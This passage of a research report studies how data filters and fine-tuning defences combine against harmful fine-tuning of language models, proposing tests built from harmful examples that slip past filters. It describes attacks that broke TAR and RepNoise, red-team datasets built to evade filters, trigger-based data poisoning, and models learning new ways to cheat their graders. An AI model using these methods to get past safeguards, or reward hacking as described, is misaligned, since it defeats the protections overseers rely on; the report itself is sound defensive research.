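(1 − *η*)/2 = min(1, 2*π*ₚ/(*π*ₚ + *π*ₙ))

A token has its full weight of 1 if both references give it the same probability. If the safe reference gives it 1% and the unsafe one 50%, its weight is about 0.04. The weight never falls below zero, so DR-SFT stops the model from learning from harmful tokens but does not train it to avoid them.

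The comparison included ordinary fine-tuning, Lisa, and Constrained SFT, an earlier method that restrains the model most strongly on the first few tokens of each answer. In the main test, every training example contained embedded harmful text. The table gives the percentage of harmful test prompts that produced a harmful answer, as judged by a GPT-4 model, for two customer tasks:

| Method | Llama 2, mathematics | Llama 2, summaries | Qwen2.5, mathematics | Qwen2.5, summaries | Gemma 3, mathematics | Gemma 3, summaries |
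|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.2 | 77.2 | 81.2 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| Lisa | 22.7 | 65.5 | 57.7 | 62.7 | 72.8 | 82.4 |
| Constrained SFT | 20.3 | 74.7 | 51.8 | 74.1 | 51.8 | 82.7 |
| DR-SFT | 1.3 | 48.7 | 33.3 | 40.9 | 42.0 | 75.4 |

DR-SFT had the lowest rate in every column, and its scores on the customer's task stayed within about four points of ordinary fine-tuning. It reached the 1% to 3% rates that An and colleagues emphasise in only two of their nine comparisons, both using Llama 2 on mathematics. With Gemma on summaries, three quarters of the harmful prompts still worked.

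A provider with a filter would face far fewer harmful examples than this. An and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on mathematics data in which only 1% of the examples contained embedded harm. The rate of harmful answers was 31.8% with ordinary fine-tuning, 28.7% with Lisa, 27.2% with Constrained SFT and 16.3% with DR-SFT. Some of the remaining harm may have come from the ordinary data, since Qwen fine-tuned with DR-SFT still had a rate of 14.2% when the upload contained only harmless summaries.

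A provider that tests a defence only on openly harmful examples can also greatly overestimate how well it works. When An and colleagues fine-tuned on such examples alone, DR-SFT held the rate to 1.8% on Qwen and 3.9% on Gemma. When they embedded harmful text from the same source in mathematics examples, the rates were 33.3% and 42.0%. The rest of the training data also differed between the two tests, so the embedding may not account for the whole gap.

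The measured harm also depends on the test prompts. In a variant of the attack, a fine-tuned Llama gave harmful answers to only 1.8% of plain harmful prompts, but to 85.5% of those that also contained a task like the customer's. DR-SFT lowered the 85.5% figure to 26.3%.

DR-SFT's lead over the other defences may be smaller in practice. An and colleagues ran most of their experiments without warm-up, the common practice of starting with a low learning rate and raising it gradually. Their table shows that on openly harmful data, warm-up cut the rate from 60.9% to 17.8% for Lisa and from 25.2% to 6.1% for Constrained SFT, while DR-SFT stayed at 2.1%. This contradicts their text, which says that warm-up makes attacks on the other defences more effective. A provider controls the learning rate, so it could add warm-up to its customers' jobs.

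The defence also depends on the 2,500 harmful examples used to train the unsafe reference. If an upload contains a kind of harm they don't cover, both references may give its harmful tokens similar probabilities, and those tokens then get full weight. A provider should therefore avoid training the unsafe reference and the upload filter on the same harmful data, so that they are less likely to miss the same harms. The weights were also lowest on the first tokens of harmful answers, where a safe model would normally refuse. DR-SFT may therefore be better at preserving refusals than at keeping out new dangerous knowledge, but An and colleagues did not test this.

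The method adds little computation. On four H200 graphics processors, training the unsafe version of Qwen took 62 seconds, and computing both references' probabilities for about 8,000 mathematics examples took 52 seconds.

### Where the missed data comes from

Hiding labels at random lets an experimenter set exactly how much data is missed and measure how protection changes. But the hidden examples are otherwise no different from the labelled ones, which makes them the easiest case for absorption. An unlabelled Spanish story, for example, is as recognisably Spanish as a labelled one. A real filter is more likely to miss unusual documents, which may activate the reserved weights less strongly. The results for SGTM and GRAM with hidden labels therefore probably overstate the protection these methods would give with a real filter of the same recall.

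The Wikipedia experiment has realistic labelling errors, but nobody counted them. The same classifier also labelled the biology test articles, so the test measures knowledge of the biology that the classifier recognises and can't show how much the model learned from the biology it missed. Measuring that would require independently labelling a sample of articles and testing the model on the ones the classifier missed.

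Another approach is to give the detector a known blind spot. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, did this for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating at its task. Their method, GRAFT, routes what the model learns from flagged cheating into a part of the model that they later delete. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return code to check its answers. The detector recognised only one way of cheating, replacing the check with one that always passed. Penalising flagged answers stopped that trick, but the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, cheating of all kinds fell to nearly zero after the deletion.

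This is encouraging for filters with systematic gaps, but weak evidence of absorption. The unflagged ways of cheating never became common during GRAFT training, perhaps because the flagged one still earned full reward. In a fixed fine-tuning dataset, the harmful examples the filter missed would be there from the start. Ward and colleagues came closer to that situation by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, some of which contained cheating. The GRAFT model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. However, cheating on code is a different problem from dangerous knowledge or compliance with harmful requests.

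Tests on deliberately constructed data, as in the DR-SFT experiments, measure how a defence performs against someone trying to get past the filter. They do not measure how often such data occurs, and a defence that fails against it might still handle a careless customer's upload. An and colleagues measured how often guard models blocked their examples but do not report removing the blocked ones before training, so their results cover both examples that a filter would catch and examples it would miss.

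None of these studies compares harmful examples hidden at random with an equal number that a filter missed, in otherwise identical training runs. It is therefore still unknown how these methods are affected by which examples a real filter misses.

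## Building a test from the examples that survive the filter

A fine-tuning provider could answer part of that question with short training runs, provided it first collected enough harmful examples that its own filter had missed. This would be a survivor test, in which every harmful example has passed a stated filter. Most published tests of defences are instead random-mix tests, in which the experimenter draws harmful examples at random from a public collection, mixes them into ordinary data and fine-tunes the model on the mixture.

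### What is wrong with the random-mix test

Suppose a provider's filter catches 98% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If a customer uploads 1,000 examples, 100 of them harmful, about 2 harmful and 855 ordinary examples get through. A random-mix test of the provider's defence would train on all 100 harmful examples, about 50 times as many as get past the filter.

Results from Ham and colleagues show how much the number matters. They mixed different numbers of harmful examples into uploads of 1,000, with school mathematics as the ordinary data and no filter. The table gives the harmful scores:

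| Defence | 0 harmful | 100 harmful | 300 harmful | 500 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 16.2 | 57.3 | 71.3 |
| Vaccine | 1.3 | 5.4 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| Booster | 2.3 | 5.9 | 65.1 | 75.0 |
| LDIFS | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| SafeInstruct | 1.0 | 6.4 | 30.9 | 53.7 |
| Lisa | 1.4 | 5.3 | 25.9 | 49.2 |

With 100 harmful examples, the five defences score within 2.3 points of one another and Booster looks like a reasonable choice, but with 300, their scores range from 7.1 to 65.1 and Booster does worse than no defence. A filter with 98% recall would reduce uploads containing 100, 300 or 500 harmful examples to 2, 6 or 10, and the table has no results between 0 and 100. If harm rose linearly over that range, two harmful examples would raise the undefended score by about 0.3 points, or three more harmful answers in 1,000.

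Random harmful examples are also a poor test because a defence can score well by handling the blatant ones that the filter would have caught, yet fail on the disguised ones that get through. An and colleagues make a similar criticism of tests that mix separate harmful examples into ordinary data, since a guard model may remove those examples before fine-tuning.

A random-mix test can also mislead in the opposite direction, making the defence look more necessary than it is, if the filter mostly passes mildly harmful examples. Hu and colleagues found that scores from OpenAI's moderation tool did not clearly separate a set of mildly harmful conversations from ordinary data. Without protection, training on those conversations led to an attack success rate of 16%, compared with 98% for openly harmful examples.

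A random-mix test is still useful for a provider that has no filter or wants to know what would happen if its filter failed completely.

### Collecting the survivors

The provider can build a survivor test in six steps:

1. Freeze the filter, including its threshold and any rule for splitting long examples.
2. Run it over a large pool of known harmful examples that played no part in training the filter or the defence.
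3. Keep the examples that pass.
4. Have an independent labeller check that they are harmful, and set aside any that are not.
5. Mix the rest into ordinary data that has already passed the same filter.
6. Fine-tune the model on the mixture with the defence, and again without it.

The pool has to be new to both layers because each does unusually well on data it has learned from, as the filter did in Ham and colleagues' experiments.

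The labelling step matters because a filter concentrates the pool's labelling mistakes. Suppose the provider's pool contains 10,000 harmful examples and 100 harmless ones mislabelled as harmful. The filter passes 200 of the harmful examples and, since it wrongly flags only 5% of harmless data, about 95 of the mislabelled ones. The share of mislabelled examples rises from about 1% of the pool to about a third of what passes. If the provider trained on this mixture without checking it, the surviving harmful examples would seem milder than they are. If the filter missed only one harmful example in a thousand, mislabelled examples would outnumber the harmful ones that passed by more than nine to one.

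A labeller who judges only content would also reject examples like the obedient-agent conversations, which contain nothing harmful but undo a model's safety training. The provider should therefore keep the rejected examples as a separate group and fine-tune a model on them too. If that model becomes harmful, the group contains damaging examples that content labels can't identify.

The pool's make-up affects the survivors more than its size does. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful examples are explicit and 1,000 are mild, and the filter misses 0.5% of the explicit ones and 15.5% of the mild ones. Overall leakage is still 2%, but 155 of the 200 survivors are mild. With a different mix of examples, the same filter would have a different leakage rate and different survivors. The provider should choose sources that resemble the harmful data it expects from customers, and record how many survivors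 come from each.

Filtering the ordinary data changes what the customer's model learns, but testers can easily forget to do it. If they mix the surviving examples into unfiltered ordinary data, the model trains on a dataset the provider would never use.

A filter such as GradShield sets a new threshold for every upload, so it has no fixed list of examples that it would pass. The tester therefore has to build whole uploads from the pool and ordinary data, run the complete filtering procedure on each one, and collect the examples that remain.

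### How large the pool has to be

The pool size follows from the leakage rate:

harmful examples needed in the pool = survivors needed / leakage rate

If a filter misses 2% of harmful prompts, a tester who wants 200 survivors needs a pool of 200 / 0.02 = 10,000 harmful prompts. The pool would be 2,000 for a filter with 90% recall and 20,000 for one with 99% recall. Ham and colleagues' filter, Ref-Teacher, caught at least 99.9% of the harmful prompts from the dataset they used, so a tester would need about 200,000 prompts from the same source. Choosing a source on which the filter does worse would be more sensible.

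These are averages, so with 10,000 harmful examples, the number of survivors would usually fall between about 170 and 230 by chance. A pool of about 11,200 gives a 95% chance of at least 200 survivors.

A typical upload would contain two survivors, but the tester needs to collect many more. A result from one pair may depend heavily on which two survivors it contains, so the tester needs to repeat the run with different pairs, and to use larger sets to see how harm grows with the number of survivors. A collection of 200 gives a hundred separate pairs, ten sets of 20 or two sets of 100.

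If the provider uses surviving examples to improve its filter or its defence, those examples are no longer a fair test of either. A new version of the filter also lets through its own set of examples, so the provider has to run the pool through it again.

### Why the survivors need ordinary data around them

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases in which adding ordinary data strengthens the effect of the examples it is mixed with. A tester who fine-tunes on the survivors alone to avoid diluting their effect may therefore weaken it.

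In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and every prompt mentioned Michael. A model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists from a copy without the instructions, using prompts that did not mention Michael. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change.

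A version of the experiment that used harmful behaviour gave a smaller effect. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on simple tasks under a system prompt that told it only to pass the grading script. After fine-tuning on 970 poisoned examples, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under that system prompt, compared with 4.3% before. When only a fifth of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, the rate was 15.7%. The same model's rate under an ordinary system prompt was 4.5%, so a standard safety test would not have detected the problem.

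The choice of ordinary data made a large difference. With a fifth of the examples still poisoned, the rate was 9.7% when the rest came from Alpaca and 6.0% when the rest were school mathematics, about the same as with poisoned examples alone.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. When every poisoned example contains both the task and an identifying feature, or trigger, training cannot tell which of them goes with the unwanted behaviour. Examples of the same task without the trigger resolve the ambiguity. In the model, the fraction of the behaviour that appears on ordinary prompts containing the trigger is

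*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n* + *c*/(*a* + *qm*))

Here *n* is the number of poisoned examples, *m* is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and the trigger, respectively, and *a* is much smaller than *c*. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, *L* is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 0.76 when 100,000 closely matched clean examples are added.

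The same formula implies that a very small number of poisoned examples has little effect, however much clean data is added. With unlimited matched data, 200 poisoned examples give *L* = 0.12 and two give about 0.001. In the German experiment, Qwen needed about 500 poisoned examples. Two examples that survive the filter are therefore unlikely to create a hidden behaviour in this way, but hundreds in one upload might.

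The effect also depended on the trigger. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from the German experiment, the model never answered in German. The surviving examples may not share a trigger, but a filter may accidentally select for one. For example, if it misses harmful text mainly in one language or format, that language or format could distinguish the survivors from the rest of the upload. The tester should therefore use ordinary data that resembles the customer's task and include some test prompts with any features the survivors share.

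### Controls

A low harmful score after training on survivors with the defence has several possible explanations. The provider can separate them by adding controls and running every dataset both with and without the defence:

| Training data | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | The customer's ordinary data causes the harm, and the survivors add nothing |
| Survivors, without the defence | The survivors do no harm, so there is nothing to defend against |
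| The same number of randomly drawn harmful examples | The number of harmful examples explains the result, and their kind makes no difference |
| Survivors of a second, different filter | The result is peculiar to one filter's blind spots |

All the datasets should be the same size, so the ordinary-only version has extra ordinary examples in place of the survivors. Otherwise the models would train for different numbers of steps.

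Harm rose after Ham and colleagues filtered general instructions, and nobody can yet explain why, partly because there was no run on ordinary examples alone.

Researchers sometimes leave out the undefended model. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* ranks three defences but has no undefended baseline, so its results can't show how much harm any of them prevented. The paper lists this among its limitations, along with an entirely harmful training set, ten test prompts and a single run of each method. Even the gap between refusal rates of 50% and 20% was not statistically significant.

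The randomly drawn examples should come from the same pool as the survivors. If the survivors do not make an undefended model harmful but the same number of random examples does, the tester knows that the test could have detected harm. If the survivors are much longer or shorter than the random examples, the tester should match the two sets by length, because longer answers give the model more harmful text to learn from.

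The second filter should work differently from the one in use. If the provider's filter is a guard model that reads content, the second could be GradShield. The choice of filter can matter a lot, since Llama Guard did better than OpenAI's moderation tool on openly harmful data but worse on obedient-agent data. Hu and colleagues did not report how many examples each filter passed, so the surviving examples may have differed in number as well as in kind.

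### Varying the dose

Two survivors per upload is only an average. If the filter missed each harmful example independently, about 13% of such uploads would contain no survivors and about 5% would contain five or more. But one customer's harmful examples tend to resemble one another, so a filter that misses one may miss them all. The average would also be two if the filter passed all 100 harmful examples from one customer in fifty and none from the other 49.

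The tester should therefore start at the expected number of survivors and go up to the full hundred, for example with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. For the provider described above, every training set could contain 850 examples, with survivors replacing ordinary ones as the dose rises. The tester can then plot harmful scores against dose for survivors and for random examples, each with and without the defence. The horizontal distance between the two undefended curves shows how potent the survivors are. If 10 survivors do as much harm as 25 random examples, each survivor does as much harm as 2.5 random examples on average.

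The tester should also spread the survivors evenly through the training data. Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained many of them. They suggest that the number of weight updates involving poisoned data may matter more than the number of poisoned examples. With batches of eight, 20 survivors can influence up to 20 updates per pass through the data if the tester spreads them out, but only three if the tester packs them into as few batches as possible.

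The dose curve depends on the starting model as well as the filter. In Ham and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmful examples in the upload produced a harmful score of 16.2 when safety training had used 10,000 examples, and 48.1 when it had used 1,000. A tester who starts from a model with less safety training than the provider's could therefore find harm that would not occur in the provider's model.

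At the lowest doses, a harmful score may be too coarse to detect any effect. Hu and colleagues use a more sensitive proxy for safety, the gap between a model's scores for "I" and "Sure" as the first word of its reply. This gap dropped sharply when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on a single harmful example but stayed fairly stable when they used a harmless one. A drop doesn't mean the model will give harmful answers, but a tester could use the gap to check whether two surviving examples have any effect on refusals.

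Testing six doses of three kinds of harmful example, plus an ordinary-only control, takes 114 runs if the tester repeats each combination three times with and without the defence. The provider can avoid most of these runs by first fine-tuning an undefended model on 100 harmful examples that survived the filter. If that model is no more harmful than one trained on ordinary data, smaller doses are unlikely to matter. One intermediate dose is also worth checking, because in some of Clarke and colleagues' experiments the effect was strongest when only part of the data was poisoned.

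### Three possible outcomes

Suppose the provider runs its pool through the filter, collects 200 confirmed survivors and starts with a dose of 20. The table shows three sets of results it might get, using invented harmful scores.

| Harmful examples in training | Defence | Defence works | Shared weakness | Harmless survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| None | On | 2 | 2 | 2 |
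| 20 survivors | Off | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| 20 survivors | On | 4 | 13 | 2 |
| 20 random | Off | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 20 random | On | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 20 survivors of a second filter | Off | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 survivors of a second filter | On | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 100 random, no filter | Off | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 random, no filter | On | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The bottom two rows show the random-mix test and are identical in every column. A provider that ran only this test would see the defence cut the score from 40 to 8, but could not tell which situation it was in.

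In the "defence works" column, ordinary data alone gives a score of 2, so the survivors add 12 points, and the defence removes 10 of them. Random examples add 6 points, and the defence removes 5. The survivors do twice as much harm, but the defence removes the same proportion of it, so the provider would have made the right decision here using the random-mix test.

The four scores for the product benchmark also come from this column, for an upload in which 20 of the 100 harmful examples get through. The score is 40 with neither layer, 8 with the defence alone, 14 with the filter alone and 4 with both. Since no model scores below 2, the benchmark should apply to the harm above that level. Subtracting 2 from each score gives 12 × 6 / 38, or 1.9, and adding the 2 back gives a predicted score of 3.9, which the pair almost exactly meets.

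In the "shared weakness" column, the defence removes only one of the 12 points that the survivors add. It still works on random examples and on the second filter's survivors, so the defence and the provider's filter probably fail on the same kind of example. Strengthening the same defence is therefore unlikely to help much. The provider could add the second filter, collect whatever passes both, and test again. It could also try a defence such as Lisa, which does not need to recognise harmful examples.

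In the "harmless survivors" column, 20 survivors cause no measurable harm even without the defence, while 20 random examples do. The filter has caught everything that matters at this dose, which is ten times the expected number. Before dropping the defence, the provider should test 100 survivors and have someone recheck the labels. If the survivors still cause no measurable harm, the defence protects only against a failure of the filter, and the provider must decide whether that protection justifies the defence's downsides for every customer.

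### Examples from an independent red team

The surviving examples described so far come from harmful data that people collected for other purposes, and they passed the filter by chance or because of its weaknesses. They are a reasonable stand-in for what a careless customer might upload, but not for what a determined attacker would.

Egler and colleagues ran their own attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged nothing in most of them. In one dataset, 1% of the examples were adversarial and the rest were ordinary. The tool flagged only ordinary examples, so deleting what it flagged would have slightly raised the adversarial share.

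In attacks like these, the attacker chooses how many harmful examples to include, and nearly all of them may pass the filter. The provider therefore can't estimate the number of survivors by multiplying the upload size by a leakage rate measured on natural data, and the formula for the pool size doesn't apply either.

To cover this case, the provider can ask a red team (a group that tests a system by trying to defeat it) to submit datasets designed to get past the filter. The team should have had no part in building the filter or the defence, because designers tend to test the weaknesses they have already thought of. Hu and colleagues tested GradShield against harmful answers that they had reworded to mislead its score, and the attack success rate after filtering was 7%, compared with 4% before any fine-tuning. That is a good result, but Hu and colleagues had also designed GradShield.

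The provider should agree in advance how much the team knows about the filter, how long it has and how many attempts it can make. It should then report the share of the team's examples that passed the filter and the harm those examples did, separately from the results for natural survivors. An average of the two would depend on how many examples of each kind were in the test, and nobody knows what proportion of real uploads come from attackers. The provider should keep the team's examples private, because they show how to get past the filter.

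### Adapting the test to a corpus filter

A developer that filters pretraining data would in principle have to pretrain another model each time the surviving documents change. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens for each of their models. Finding harmful documents that pass the filter also takes more work. At the invented audit's rate of 3 harmful documents in 4,000, a developer would have to label about 267,000 passed documents to collect 200. Running the frozen filter over 10,000 known harmful documents would be much easier, but those may be mostly scientific papers, which could be quite different from the harmful web pages that the filter misses. A sensible compromise is to take most of the survivors from a known collection and compare them with the few that an audit finds.

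The developer then has two substitutes that need less compute than full pretraining. One is to pretrain small models on the filtered corpus plus a controlled number of survivors, the harmful documents that the filter missed. Shilov and colleagues controlled leakage by hiding labels at random, and a survivor test would replace those randomly chosen documents with ones that a real filter had missed. Their method of converting a model's loss into an equivalent amount of training text would also show how many randomly chosen harmful documents would have the same effect as the survivors.

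Small models have serious limits as stand-ins. Shilov and colleagues' largest model had only 254 million parameters, too few for meaningful results on tests of dangerous capabilities, so they relied on loss. Gu and colleagues found with invented biographies that a small model can learn almost nothing from a share of text that teaches a large model a lot, and the same may be true of harmful text. A small corpus also cannot match a large one in both the number and the share of survivors, so the developer should run one test that matches each. If the full corpus has 100 million documents and 69,000 survivors, a corpus of one million would need 690 survivors to match the share. Matching the number would take 69,000, which would make up 6.9% of the corpus.

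The other substitute is continued pretraining. The developer takes a checkpoint of the full-sized filtered model, trains it further on filtered text with surviving harmful documents mixed in, and then adds the post-training safeguard to one copy but not to another. As with a fine-tuning service, the controls use filtered text only, the same number of randomly chosen harmful documents, or the survivors of a different filter.

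Souly and colleagues used this approach to study backdoors without pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch. They resumed training from a public checkpoint halfway through its original run and added poisoned text for up to 300 steps. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, as it had in the models they trained from scratch. This match is encouraging, but the backdoor switched the model's language, and knowledge of a subject may behave differently.

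They also found that the backdoor gradually weakened when they continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples, even though the attack had worked almost every time at the start. Real survivors are scattered through a corpus, and most come long before the end of training. A developer who adds survivors at the end and tests the model immediately will probably overestimate their effect. It would be better to test the model immediately and again after a long stretch of training on filtered text.

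Continued pretraining has another limit, which changing the schedule can't remove. The filtered model has already trained on every harmful document that the filter missed. The developer can measure the effect of adding more harmful documents that pass the filter, but has no version of the model trained without the original ones to measure their effect against.

In either design, the developer should measure the unwanted knowledge both before and after the fine-tuning attack. The biology papers in O'Brien and colleagues' main attack averaged about 6,400 tokens, so 200 surviving examples of that length would total roughly 1.3 million tokens, compared with the 305 million used in the attack. After that much harmful training, any difference the surviving examples had made would probably be too small to see, so prompt-based attacks and very short fine-tuning runs are the tests most likely to reveal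 it.

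## Attacking, scoring and analysing the combined pipeline

After collecting the examples that survive filtering, a tester has to decide how hard to attack the model. Researchers who repeated published tests of defences found that small changes to the attack could make a successful defence fail. Results from testing all four arms against a single fixed attack are therefore weak evidence that the two layers work together.

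### How claims fell when the settings changed

Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise, and its developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the released versions of both models again in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

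Qi and colleagues sometimes got past a defence just by repeating the original attack. RepNoise's test code did not shuffle the training examples, so every run gave the same result. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the learning rates left the model about as harmful as undefended Llama 2. They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biology test to about 45%. In the repeats, each of the three raised accuracy above 60% at least once, close to the model's accuracy before TAR.

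Qi and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, meaning one tailored to TAR's weakness. They noticed that the training loss jumped in the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large, and suspected that this was damaging the model before the attacker could make progress. They raised the learning rate over 100 steps instead of 30 and then gradually lowered it, which made the attack much more reliable.

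Harmless data could undo the defences too. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples largely restored a RepNoise-defended model's tendency to answer harmful questions. Those examples could not have taught the model the harmful information that RepNoise was meant to remove, so RepNoise had probably only hidden it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reports that some fine-tuning defences leave harmful knowledge in the model, where people can extract it without any fine-tuning.

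In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for attack settings. They tested 21 models with public weights, five of which already had a published defence. For each model and fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings. They kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack.

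They then tried a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, Qwen3-8B scored 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no version of Booster or TAR in the same experiment scored below 0.82. The weak attack is closer to what a fine-tuning provider faces after filtering, so Booster could be useful to a provider but almost useless for released weights. Its benefit varied between models even under the weak attack, and Llama-3-8B with tuned Booster still scored 0.41.

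### Setting the attack budget

The attack should cover whatever the attacker controls, which differs greatly between the two pipelines:

| Setting | Released weights | Fine-tuning service |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | From a few dozen to many thousands | The provider's usual number of passes, and the most a customer can choose |
| Learning rate | A wide search, such as 0.000001 to 0.001 | The provider's own schedule, plus any values a customer can set |
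| Weights trained | All of them, and small added sets of several sizes | Whatever the service trains |
| Harmful data | All-harmful sets and mixtures | Survivors at several doses, and datasets from a red team |
| Harmless data | Ordinary text with no link to the unwanted subject | Each common type of customer task |

The test should include low-rank fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added weights, even though it changes less of the model. It largely broke TAR in both the original tests and the repeats. In the version Qi and colleagues examined, the main result averaged 28 attacks, only two of them low-rank. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 28%, which looks like near-complete protection, but an attacker would use one of the two that work. The tester should therefore report the result of the most successful attack alongside the average.

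A tester should report an attack's budget in examples and tokens as well as steps, because the amount of data per step varies. The attacks on TAR used up to 64 examples per step, so 1,000 steps covered up to 64,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues used 16 per step, so their longest setting, 1,024 steps, covered about 16,000.

The search should run separately in each arm, with the same number of trials. If the tester reuses the undefended model's best settings in every arm, the defended arms face an attack tuned for a different model and look safer than they are. The tester should then score the chosen setting on fresh prompts, because picking the highest score from the search overstates the harmful rate. If 40 settings all have a true harmful rate of 10% and the tester tries each on 300 prompts, the best will appear to reach about 13.7% by luck alone, assuming independent errors.

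Limiting how much ability the model can lose, as Hossain and colleagues did, keeps the search from choosing attacks that severely degrade the model. Without such a limit, the most harmful full fine-tuning run on Qwen3-8B cut the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. An attacker would gain little from a model that weak, even if it readily complied with harmful requests.

Random variation between runs also matters differently in each pipeline. A provider worried about careless customers needs the average result, because each customer's job runs once. An attacker with the weights can repeat an attack and keep the best model. If an attack succeeds in one in five runs, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success.

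No tester can cover every possible attack, so a claim that a filter and a defence compose has to state its limits. Qi and colleagues give the example of a TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The claim should be as specific about the attacker's tools and time.

### Attacking both layers at once

The test needs to include the best known attack on each layer and at least one attack on both layers together. For released weights, an obvious candidate for the combined attack is to fine-tune the model and then supply the information that filtering removed in the prompt, which defeated every model in *Deep Ignorance*. A tester who tried these two steps only separately would have concluded that the combined defences resisted both.

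In a fine-tuning service, the attacker's data has to pass the filter and then make the model harmful despite the training-time defence. Data designed only to pass the filter may be too mild to affect the model, and data designed only to overcome the defence may be filtered out before training. A red team that attacks one layer at a time will therefore make the combination look stronger than it is. The team should judge each attempt by how harmful the model is after both filtering and defended fine-tuning.

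### Checking the judge

The harmful score depends on the judge as well as the model. Hossain and colleagues scored the same attacks twice, first with GPT-4o-mini following a written rubric and then with a smaller model trained to imitate the rubric's scores. Averaged over the malicious attacks, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 with the first judge and 0.76 with the second. A version protected by CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, scored 0.85 and 0.70, so the defence showed no benefit under the first judge and a modest one under the second.

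A judge's false alarms do the most damage when little harm remains. Suppose that a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The score it reports is then

reported rate = 0.90 × true rate + 0.01 × (1 − true rate)

In an invented example, the true rates are 40% with neither layer, 4% with the filter, 5% with the defence and 0.5% with both. The pair meets the product benchmark exactly, since 4 × 5 / 40 = 0.5. The judge's measured rates would be 36.6%, 4.56%, 5.45% and 1.45%. Those figures give a benchmark of 0.68%, so the pair appears to leave more than twice as much harm as the benchmark predicts. False alarms like these could also partly explain why Ham and colleagues' filtered scores have a floor of about 1.

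To estimate the judge's error rates, people should label a sample of answers without knowing which arm each came from. If 2% of answers are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain about four harmful ones, so the sample should include extra answers that the judge flagged, and the estimates should correct for this oversampling. Each arm needs its own sample, because a defence can change the style of the answers and therefore the mistakes the judge makes.

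### Testing knowledge

When the first layer is a corpus filter, the tester also has to measure the model's knowledge. The biology test needs O'Brien and colleagues' two corrections for guessing.

Changing the question format can reveal knowledge that a defence has hidden. The first released version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test, which is chance, when Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D. Accuracy rose above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers match each written answer to an option. A tester should use at least two formats, and people should read some of the answers.

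### Models that are broken rather than safe

TAR's developers released a second version, which stayed near chance in the chat format too. But it often answered harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it still scored 55.0%, compared with 65.7%. A tester who checked only multiple-choice accuracy would therefore have underestimated the damage.

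A model can also look safe because it is weak. After malicious attacks, the smallest base Qwen3 model had an average StrongREJECT score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The two refused about equally often, in 12% and 10% of cases, and the small model scored lower mostly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

The tester should sort answers into refusals, harmless replies, harmful replies and nonsense. If adding a second defence turns harmful replies into nonsense, the harmfulness score falls just as it would if the model had started refusing, but the customer has a broken model. Measuring accuracy on the customer's task, including tasks that need written answers, would reveal this.

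The evaluation should also count refusals of harmless requests. XSTest, part of the TamperBench software, measures these using harmless requests that sound dangerous. All four arms should include it, because each layer may cause a few more refusals and the total may be more than customers will accept.

TAR also shows why the no-conflict criterion needs a separate score for each kind of harm. Its developers trained the second version to suppress bioweapons knowledge, but the rate of harmful answers on SORRY-Bench, a general set of harmful requests, rose from 22.2% to 32.2%.

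### An interval for the interaction

The tester should give every arm the same prompts, because some prompts draw harmful answers far more easily than others. The tester should also repeat the training several times in each arm and, in a survivor test, use a different set of survivors each time.

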